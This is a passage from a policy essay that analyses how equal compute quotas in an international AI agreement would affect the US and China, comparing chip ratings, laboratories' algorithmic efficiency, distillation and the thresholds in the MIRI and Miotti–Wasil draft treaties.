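If the Chinese laboratory used 10 times less compute, the ratio is 0.49, and the Chinese laboratory is about twice as efficient as the American one. If it used 3 times less, the ratio is 1.6, and the American laboratory is more efficient. The two are equally efficient if the Chinese laboratory used 4.9 times less. The table repeats the calculation for the shortest and longest lags Epoch AI found.

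| Lag | US lead in effective compute | If the Chinese model used 10 times less compute | If it used 3 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 times | China 4 times as efficient | China 1.2 times as efficient |
| 7 months | 4.9 times | China 2 times as efficient | US 1.6 times as efficient |
| 14 months | 24 times | US 2.4 times as efficient | US 7.9 times as efficient |

The growth rates are uncertain too. If algorithms improve 10 times a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a seven-month lag would equal a 9.8-fold gap in effective compute, and a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of the compute would be about as efficient as its US rival. The rate in this formula must be for progress at the frontier, so MIRI's catch-up figures don't apply.

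Ho and colleagues' results allow a check that doesn't depend on assumed growth rates. They found that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, or 0.32 units in seven months. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives a lead of about 7 times in effective compute, or 5 to 15 times with the values of k from the separate model families. The point at which the two countries' algorithms are equal could therefore lie well above 4.9.

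The compute ratio depends on which models one compares. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Alibaba, one of China's leading developers, had two models in 2025 that both scored 145.3 on the index. By that estimate, GPT-5 took about 14 times as much compute as the smaller one, a version of Qwen3-235B, but only 4.4 times as much as the larger one, Qwen3-Max. The first ratio is above 4.9 and the second is below it.

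Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. That comparison covers everything the companies did with their chips, including experiments and serving customers, but the formula uses only the training compute of two particular models. Public data don't show which country's laboratories have the better algorithms, let alone how much better they are.

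### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

The best-known case for Chinese efficiency is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, from January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, compared with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If the two were equally capable, DeepSeek had a multiplier of 10 relative to OpenAI.

The figure for R1 is fairly reliable, because DeepSeek published the model and details of its training. The figure for o1 is a guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and spent little on post-training. If the true figure were a third as large, the multiplier would drop to about 3. R1 also came out about four months after o1, and general progress at 3 times a year would account for a factor of 1.4 over that period. R1 matched o1 only on some benchmarks, and DeepSeek already knew from o1 that reasoning models worked.

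A comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, relies less on guesswork. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and gives it a score of 141.6. DeepSeek's update of R1 three months later scored 141.8 with about an eighth of the compute. After allowing for three months of progress, DeepSeek was about six times as efficient. However, Epoch AI lists the same compute for the January and May versions of R1, so it apparently leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for the update.

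Statistical evidence from a larger set of models suggests the opposite. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models from late 2022 to March 2025. They predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release date and developer. The part of the score associated with the developer can be converted into a multiplier for compute efficiency relative to small developers. This multiplier is 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 10 for OpenAI, calculated from the published coefficients, so OpenAI is more than four times as efficient as DeepSeek by this measure.

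Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. The standard error for OpenAI is nearly as large as the estimate, and the compute figures for its models are an outside website's guesses. Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models such as R1 and o1, so DeepSeek may have been inefficient at building the kind of model they studied but efficient at building the reasoning models that replaced it.

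Outsiders know little about newer models such as Kimi K3. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate its pre-training compute at about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, counting the usual six operations per token for each of the 104 billion parameters that K3 uses at a time. Moonshot had not disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, so they borrowed the figure of 35 trillion from Meituan's LongCat 2.0. The same calculation gives 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for 20 trillion tokens and 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for 70 trillion.

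Even if K3's compute were known exactly, there would be no suitable model to compare it with, because OpenAI has not published the compute used for the two models that scaling01 ranks on either side of it. The nearest US model for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is GPT-5, which is 11 months older. K3 appears to have used about a third of GPT-5's compute and to score 5.5 points higher. But if ordinary progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, 11 months of it would cut the requirement to little more than a third, and several published rates are higher. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Moonshot has better algorithms than OpenAI has today.

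K3 may also be less efficient to run. According to scaling01, it has more parameters than some competing US models and generally needs more reasoning to reach an answer. Both increase the compute needed for inference, which estimates based on training compute don't include.

### Differences within one country

Laboratories in the same country can differ in algorithmic efficiency by as much as any plausible gap between the United States and China. In February 2025, the American companies xAI and Anthropic released flagship models a week apart. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, over ten times as much as Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 3 still scored slightly lower, at 138.7 against 141.6, so Anthropic's multiplier relative to xAI was at least 10 on this measure.

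The results from Mertens and colleagues don't divide along national lines either. Converted in the same way, their coefficients give multipliers of about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google and 9 for Anthropic. Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba's Qwen team is at about 7 and 01.AI at about 23. Nvidia and Microsoft have the highest multipliers, at around 60. Both released mostly small models in this period, and Microsoft trained its Phi series largely on synthetic text, which can make small models do very well on tests.

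Models from a single company also vary widely in efficiency. After accounting for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a company may tune one model for a narrow purpose that the test doesn't measure. It still makes an estimate of a laboratory's multiplier depend heavily on which of its models one picks.

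These large multipliers come mostly from small models. For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. Over the period they studied, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold. A laboratory with excellent training methods can match last year's best model with little compute, but it has much more trouble matching this year's best without comparable compute.

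### Invention, copying and distillation

Whether a laboratory can make up for having little compute by using it more efficiently depends on where the efficiency gains come from. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute. Such a laboratory could invent better methods, copy its rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps that laboratory more than it helps its rivals.

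A shortage of compute gives a laboratory a reason to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed an attention method that saves memory and a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, that needs less compute. A richer laboratory may be reluctant to risk an expensive training run on an untested idea. But new methods have to be tested in experiments, and experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies use. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review by a University of Chicago team published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Richer laboratories can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI concludes that, if anything, laboratories with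 more compute are better placed to invent new algorithms.

Laboratories often copy one another's advances quickly. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a program that used about half the compute and scored 80% on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1, and the author has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

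Still, leaders can copy followers too, and Chinese laboratories that publish their models and methods are easy to copy. A follower must also train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the research. When copying does spare a laboratory research, a multiplier based on the compute of the final run won't include the saving. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run may be a fifth or less of the total compute used to develop a model.

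Distillation helps followers most, because only they have a stronger model to learn from. In some cases it has saved a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model BERT with 3% of the training compute. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba, these needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundred times less on a mathematics test. The savings on broad ability are probably smaller. Olmo 3, an open model, beat comparable models on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens, but its developers used other techniques as well as distillation.

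Distillation doesn't require much data either. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and says that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens. How much any such training improved the Chinese models is unknown.

Distillation gives a small model only part of a large model's ability. The distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%, but the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers aimed at. A laboratory that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The leading companies can also withhold their best models or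 sell access only to selected customers.

An Epoch AI author guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap "several times" smaller but does not close it. If so, a Chinese laboratory that distills a rival's model could look several times more efficient than its own methods would make it. Its multiplier could fall if the rival cut off access.

### How scale and choice of test change the multiplier

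Using a single multiplier for a laboratory assumes that its methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of various sizes. They compared the LSTM, a design common until about 2017, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

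The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the compute that developers were using in 2023 implies that the change of design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Most other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as different ways of encoding the position of a word, saved about the same proportion at every scale and together reduced compute by a factor of less than 10. The combined savings were also smaller than the product of the separate ones. Multiplying the savings from one set of changes, each tested alone, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes saved only a factor of 7.9 when used together.

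If some methods save more compute at larger scale, a laboratory with a lot of compute gets a higher multiplier from the same method than a laboratory with little. Part of the apparent US lead in algorithms could therefore come from larger training runs. A Chinese laboratory's multiplier could also rise once it had enough chips to use its methods at full scale.

The largest savings in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis are extrapolations. Their biggest models had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model, and Epoch AI points out that the trend lines extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Ho and colleagues recognise that savings may depend on scale but lacked the data to test this, so their equation uses the same k for all sizes.

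The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary transformer they are always twice as efficient, so the yearly improvement is zero. Two negotiators could therefore study the same models and disagree about how fast a laboratory's algorithms are improving.

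Multipliers also vary by test. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with hard mathematics problems, the spread in efficiency between models from the same developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models are better at programming than their overall capability predicts and worse at working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's show the reverse pattern.

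The differences can be large for abilities that matter to security. According to scaling01, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on many self-reported programming benchmarks. But it only matched the older Claude Opus 4.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. A multiplier based on the programming scores would put Z.ai nearly level with Anthropic, while one based on the cyberattack tests would put it well behind.

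## What happens when both differences meet an equal quota?

A state's effective compute is the product of its hardware and its algorithms, so an advantage in one can enlarge or cancel an advantage in the other. In a hypothetical example, State A resembles the United States and uses only Nvidia GB300s, while State B resembles China and uses only Huawei Ascend 950DTs. Both get the same quota, which allows A to hold 100,000 GB300s.

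The example uses the ratios that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham modelled. One GB300 does 8 to 10 times the training work of a 950DT and 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference work, and its peak 16-bit performance is 4.5 to 5.1 times as high. All results derived from these ratios are also modelled estimates.

### The same quota in different units

If the quota counts chips, B also gets 100,000. A can then do 8 to 10 times as much training as B and about three times as much inference.

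If the quota counts rated performance at 16 bits, B may hold 450,000 to 510,000 chips. A can then do about 1.6 (8 ÷ 5.1) to 2.2 (10 ÷ 4.5) times as much training as B, which is A's training advantage per chip divided by its advantage in rated performance.

For inference, the same division gives 0.57 to 0.73, so B can do 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as A. This is because the quota limits arithmetic, while inference depends more on memory bandwidth. A 950DT has about half the bandwidth of a GB300 but only about a fifth of its peak 16-bit performance, so B may hold four and a half to five 950DTs for each of A's GB300s. Together, those 950DTs have more than twice the bandwidth of one GB300.

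If the quota rates chips at 4 bits, where the GB300's peak is 6.75 times that of B's chip, B may hold 675,000 chips. A's advantage in training then falls to between 1.2 and 1.5 times, and B's advantage in inference grows to between 2.0 and 2.3 times. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure US officials use to restrict China's chips, gives the same result because it scores the GB300 on its very fast 4-bit mode. A quota based on TPP would therefore allow B more chips than one based on 16-bit performance.

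| Quota unit | 950DTs that B may hold | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | A does 8–10 times as much | A does 2.9–3.3 times as much |
| Rated performance at 16 bits | 450,000–510,000 | A does 1.6–2.2 times as much | B does 1.4–1.8 times as much |
| Rated performance at 4 bits, or TPP | 675,000 | A does 1.2–1.5 times as much | B does 2.0–2.3 times as much |
| Operations performed | No limit | Equal | Equal |

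The training figures are the weakest, because the ratio of 8 to 10 assumes that A's engineers achieve high utilisation on their GB300s. At the lower utilisation of the Beam run on B300s, the ratio would be below 4. Even at 4, a 16-bit quota would let B do 1.1 to 1.3 times as much training as A.

Under a quota on operations, states with unequal hardware can do the same amount of computation each year, but the state with better chips can finish it sooner. Suppose each state has 50,000 chips and may perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year, enough for seven pre-training runs the size of Kimi K3's. On Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimates of 5 and 49 days per run, A could finish all seven in five weeks, even if it studied each model before deciding how to train the next, while B would need 343 days. B could catch up by buying more chips. It would need about 81,000 to finish one run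 in 30 days.

### Dividing a quota between training and inference

Real states do both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training. If A does the same, it uses 50,000 GB300s for inference. B can match that inference with 145,000 to 165,000 of its 950DTs.

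Under a 16-bit quota, B has 285,000 to 365,000 chips left, which can do the training work of 28,500 to about 45,600 GB300s. A has 50,000 GB300s for training, so its advantage is 1.1 to 1.8 times, down from 1.6 to 2.2 times when both states only train. Under a 4-bit quota, B has at least 510,000 chips left, equivalent to at least 51,000 GB300s. B would then match A in inference and slightly exceed it in training, so the choice of number format could decide which state comes out ahead.

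A's advantage also depends on how much of their training budget its laboratories spend on reinforcement learning. A model mostly generates answers during reinforcement learning, so as that share rises, the gap moves closer to the inference figures, where a rated-performance quota favours B.

### Adding the algorithmic multiplier

It is unclear which country's laboratories have the better algorithms, so the next table multiplies A's advantage in training by three possible values of its algorithmic multiplier relative to B. The values range from one third, where B's laboratories are three times as efficient as A's, to 3, where A's are three times as efficient as B's. The evidence allows a wider range, since the lags between American and Chinese models are compatible with anything from a fourfold Chinese advantage to a nearly eightfold American one.

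| Quota unit | A's multiplier is ⅓ | A's multiplier is 1 | A's multiplier is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | A leads by 2.7–3.3 times | A leads by 8–10 times | A leads by 24–30 times |
| Rated performance at 16 bits | B leads by 1.4–1.9 times | A leads by 1.6–2.2 times | A leads by 4.7–6.7 times |
| Rated performance at 4 bits, or TPP | B leads by 2.0–2.5 times | A leads by 1.2–1.5 times | A leads by 3.6–4.4 times |
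| Operations performed | B leads by 3 times | Equal | A leads by 3 times |

The figures are for effective training compute and don't extend to inference, which the published multipliers leave out.

If the quota counts chips, A stays ahead in every column. B's laboratories would have to be 8 to 10 times as efficient to make up for the hardware. Under a 16-bit quota, they would have to be only 1.6 to 2.2 times as efficient, which is well within the range of the estimates.

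The uncertainty about algorithms is also much larger than the remaining hardware difference. Moving from the left column to the right changes the result ninefold, while the hardware gap is at most 2.2 times. Even if negotiators removed that gap by refining the chip ratings, they might still not know which state their agreement favoured.

A quota might change the multiplier. If part of the American lead in algorithms comes from methods that save more compute in larger runs, a quota that made the two countries' runs equally large would remove that part.

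### From ratios to months

A twofold gap in effective compute is hard to picture. It is easier to ask how long the state that is behind would need to reach the other's current level. If its effective compute grows by the same factor each year,

months behind = 12 × ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a twofold gap amounts to about three months of growth.

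If a quota stops compute from growing in both states, algorithms are the only remaining source of growth. They improve by a factor of 3 a year, so the state that is behind needs about seven and a half months to cover the same twofold gap. The ratio between the states has not changed, but the second state's lag in reaching each new capability is more than four months longer than it would be without the quota. A difference that hardly matters in a fast-growing industry may therefore matter a great deal under a quota.

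| Gap in effective compute | Compute and algorithms grow 15 times a year | Compute frozen, algorithms improve 10 times a year | Compute frozen, algorithms improve 3 times a year | Compute frozen, algorithms improve 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 5 months | 6 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 9 times | 10 months | 11 months | 24 months | 38 months |

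In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, the best guess for the rate is 10 times a year, and the low end of the range is 2 times a year. At 10 times a year, freezing compute lengthens the lag only a little, because algorithms already accounted for most of the growth.

But progress in algorithms might slow once compute stopped growing. The essay suggests that much of the measured progress may come from methods that work best in larger runs. If so, laboratories that can't enlarge their runs would miss those gains, and the right-hand column becomes more realistic. However, the essay also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A freeze on compute would not stop that kind of progress.

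B might also catch up faster than the table implies, because it can copy what A has already done. At the 60-fold annual rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, B would overcome a twofold disadvantage and reach A's current level in about two months. At the median rate of 16-fold a year, it would take about three months. Copying depends on A's methods becoming public or its models being open to distillation. If A's laboratories prevented both, the lag would be closer to the one in the table.

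### Can both states fill the quota?

So far, both states have used their whole quota, but B may not be able to. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but only about 320,000 of them will be 950DTs, because China is short of high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total will be 950PRs, and most of the rest will be older 910Cs.

A 16-bit quota would allow B at least 450,000 950DTs to match A's 100,000 GB300s. If B got every 950DT that Huawei made that year, it could do the training work of only 32,000 to 40,000 GB300s. A would do 2.5 to 3.1 times as much training as B, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 times if B could fill its quota. The result would be the same with 4-bit ratings, because B still couldn't get enough chips to fill its quota. A quota on operations wouldn't help either, unless A left its chips idle for part of the year.

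The difference in the two companies' total output is far larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Even under the estimates most favorable to Huawei, it would make only 6% as much. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay around 1% through 2028.

The number of chips a country holds differs from the number its companies make. Nvidia sells chips around the world, and China has Nvidia chips that were bought legally or smuggled in, as well as chips from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 in 2025. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the ratio of total American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

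Other estimates range more widely, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies just over 5%, or about 14 to 1. That count leaves out smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. Even estimates of legal production conflict. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that the US government estimated Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

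### Why the level of the quota may matter most

With a ratio this large, the effect of an equal quota depends mainly on how high the quota is. Suppose A now holds 20 million H100-equivalents and B holds 2 million. B's figure is close to the total for China implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

| Quota for each state, in H100-equivalents | What A must give up | Share of its quota that B can fill | A's rated compute relative to B's |
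|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | Nothing | 7% | 10 times |
| 10 million | Half its compute | 20% | 5 times |
| 4 million | 80% | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 million | 90% | 100% | Equal |

At 30 million, the quota limits neither state for now, although A would reach it first. At any level between 2 and 20 million, A has to give up compute and B does not. Lowering the quota from 10 million to 4 million cuts A's rated compute from five times B's to twice B's. Rating chips at 4 bits instead of 16 would raise the number of 950DTs that B may hold by at most half, but at a quota of 10 million B has no more chips to add. An adjustment could still have an effect if it counted each of A's GB300s as more compute, but that would amount to lowering A's quota.

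The quotas that would make the two states equal are very low by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a quota of 2 million would leave only about 300,000 for all other American companies. The same quota would be large for China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, and the quota would allow B nearly 25 data centres of that size.

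B's spare quota would also be valuable because B could add chips while A's total stayed the same. B's speed would depend on where its chips come from. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. At that rate, B would take eight years to go from 2 million to 10 million, even if none of its chips wore out. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030 alone, enough to fill the quota within a year.

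Imports could fill it sooner. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million Nvidia H200s, each roughly equal to an H100 in peak performance. Deliveries on that scale would double B's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

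If A makes the chips that B needs, A's export policy determines how much of an equal quota B can use. Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend that the United States limit its sales to keep a lead of about 8 or 9 to 1. Under a quota of 10 million, A's lead would already be down to 5 to 1, so a government following this advice would sell B no chips. A could then comply fully with the quota and still keep B at about a fifth of A's compute, as long as B had no other large source of chips.

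## Should equal treatment mean equal computation or equal capability?

An agreement could treat states equally by allowing each the same amount of computation, or by allowing each enough to build similarly capable AI. As long as chips and algorithms differ, it can't do both. It could also set equality aside and hold every developer below the capability level that seems dangerous, however that affects the balance between states. Whether negotiators need to adjust quotas depends on which aim they choose.

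### The same computation for everyone

The main attraction of equal computation is that inspectors need to find out only how many chips a state has or what those chips did, not how good its models are or why. Arms-control treaties often use plain numbers for similar reasons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cite it in their 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and note that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer wording.

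An equal quota also gives laboratories a reason to improve their algorithms. Suppose two states may each perform 100 units of computation. If one raises its algorithmic multiplier from 1 to 3, its effective compute rises from 100 to 300, and it keeps the whole gain. Because the quota doesn't depend on efficiency, a state can't get a larger one by appearing inefficient, and laboratories don't have to reveal their methods to justify their state's quota.

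Critics can object that equal compute quotas favour states that already have better chips and algorithms. Supporters can answer that counting operations removes the advantage in chips, and that algorithms spread, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. But a quota that froze compute would probably lengthen that lag.

Equal computation may also work against an agreement meant to reduce danger. Once no state may use more compute than another, better algorithms become the main way to get ahead. Governments would move money and researchers from data centres to algorithm research, which is much harder for inspectors to detect. Supporters can reply that this research needs compute too, so a tight quota would slow it down, but that is true only if the quota covers experiments as well as final training runs.

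### Similar capability for everyone

The case for equal capability is that governments want compute in order to build capable models. A government that signs an agreement can no longer catch up by buying more chips, so an equal number of FLOP is of little use to it if its models stay a year behind its rival's.

Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states' incentives when they sign may depend heavily on the capability gap between the leading state and the next. Finke also assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for breaking an agreement, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputation. On that assumption, a state that saw itself falling behind could leave with little penalty, and the agreement's survival might depend on states having similar capabilities.

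Finke's recommendations take states' relative positions into account, even though the proposed agreement is meant to protect everyone from catastrophe. Finke proposes requiring only four months' notice to withdraw, about as long as the fastest build of a large AI data centre has taken so far. Signatories could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that was building one.

The usual objection to equal capability is that it rewards inefficiency. Suppose State A has a multiplier of 3 and State B a multiplier of 1. To give both an effective compute of 300, the agreement allows A 100 units of computation and B 300. B then improves its algorithms until its multiplier is also 3. If the agreement recalculates the quotas, B's falls to 100 and its effective compute stays at 300, so B has funded research that gained it no effective compute. If the quotas stay unchanged, B's effective compute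 rises to 900, three times A's.

Supporters can present the first outcome as an advantage. An agreement meant to slow AI down need not reward better algorithms, and states have less reason to race for algorithms that give them no lead. However, a laboratory could develop better methods in secret, deliberately do badly in the tests that determine its country's quota, and use the methods fully if the agreement collapsed.

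The reason a state is behind also matters. US export controls are part of why Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's, so China could argue that the United States should not benefit from a gap it helped to create. That argument doesn't apply to differences caused by a laboratory's own choices. By one comparison, xAI got at most a tenth as much out of its training compute as Anthropic did, and few governments would accept a larger American quota to make up for xAI's lower efficiency.

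Two states can also have equal capability at different levels. In the example, the agreement could give B 300 units, or it could leave B at 100 and cut A to 33. Both options make the states equal, but the first allows three times as much effective compute. People who worry mainly about catastrophe care more about that difference than about whether the states are equal.

### The same ceiling on danger

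Scher and colleagues start from the premise that if an advanced AI system could kill everyone, it hardly matters which country builds it. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On this view, fairness between states is worth pursuing only as far as it helps persuade them to sign an agreement and comply with it.

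Scher and colleagues' draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in every country. Before a run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Developers may use up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train existing models further. Scher and colleagues use compute as a proxy for capability because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

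The draft also bars clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a banned run.

The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,840. The two figures agree for the H100, but an Nvidia B300 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents by the first and 3.4 by the second, because TPP includes its very fast 4-bit mode. The draft measures a cluster by its total TPP, so an owner could keep 4 B300s or 31 Huawei 950DTs without monitoring. Scher and colleagues recognise that memory also matters but consider speed more important. Such a rough unit does little harm here, because it only determines which clusters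 inspectors must watch. A quota that divided compute between states would need a much more precise unit.

For training runs, the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one operation rather than half, so a laboratory can't fit more operations under its limit by switching to less precise numbers.

A new technical body would test models trained within the limits and propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately, but an Executive Council would have to approve any change lasting more than thirty days. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so these two states would have more power than others to change a limit that applies equally to all.

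### Why the MIRI draft restricts research

As Finke points out, AI would keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute because developers would find better data and algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today, slightly more than the estimated compute behind Kimi K3. After a little over four years at that rate, the unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do in a week what takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today. At a factor of 10 a year, this would take two years.

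The draft would restrict the research itself. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress at once.

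Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. This might narrow the gap in algorithms between the two leading countries without anyone calculating a multiplier, because both would work from the same list and each country's inspectors would see the other's training code. Other states would get the list but not what the inspectors learn about how to use the techniques.

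Enforcement would rely on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff. They concede that a small project might need just a few researchers and ordinary hardware. If such projects escaped notice, the state better at hiding them would gain a secret algorithmic lead.

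Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty also sets a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for every state, but it doesn't restrict research. Miotti and Wasil expect algorithmic progress to make smaller amounts of compute dangerous over time, so the parties would meet at least once a year to review the ceiling. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the parties would have to lower it to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP within three years to keep the same limit on capability.

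| | MIRI draft | Miotti and Wasil's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Oversight of training | Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| Operations that count | Operations in any number format | 32-bit operations |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Owners may keep running them | States must prohibit their possession and use |
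| Response to better algorithms | Research bans and revised thresholds | Revised thresholds |
| Who revises the thresholds | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | All parties, and later an international agency |

Taken literally, the definition of a FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's draft would leave out most AI training, since laboratories mainly use 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

### What a single ceiling costs

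A ceiling that applies to everyone has to be low enough for the most efficient laboratory. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and three laboratories have multipliers of 1, 3 and 10. They would reach that point with 10<sup>25</sup>, 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A common ceiling must therefore be no higher than 10<sup>24</sup>, and the first laboratory has to stop at a tenth of what it could safely use. In general,

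highest safe ceiling = dangerous effective compute ÷ largest multiplier

Giving each laboratory its own ceiling would avoid this waste. But an inefficient laboratory could catch up by hiring a rival's researchers or copying a published method. Its ceiling would then be ten times too high, and inspectors might not find out until the model existed. Defenders of a common ceiling can argue that the unused margin protects against this.

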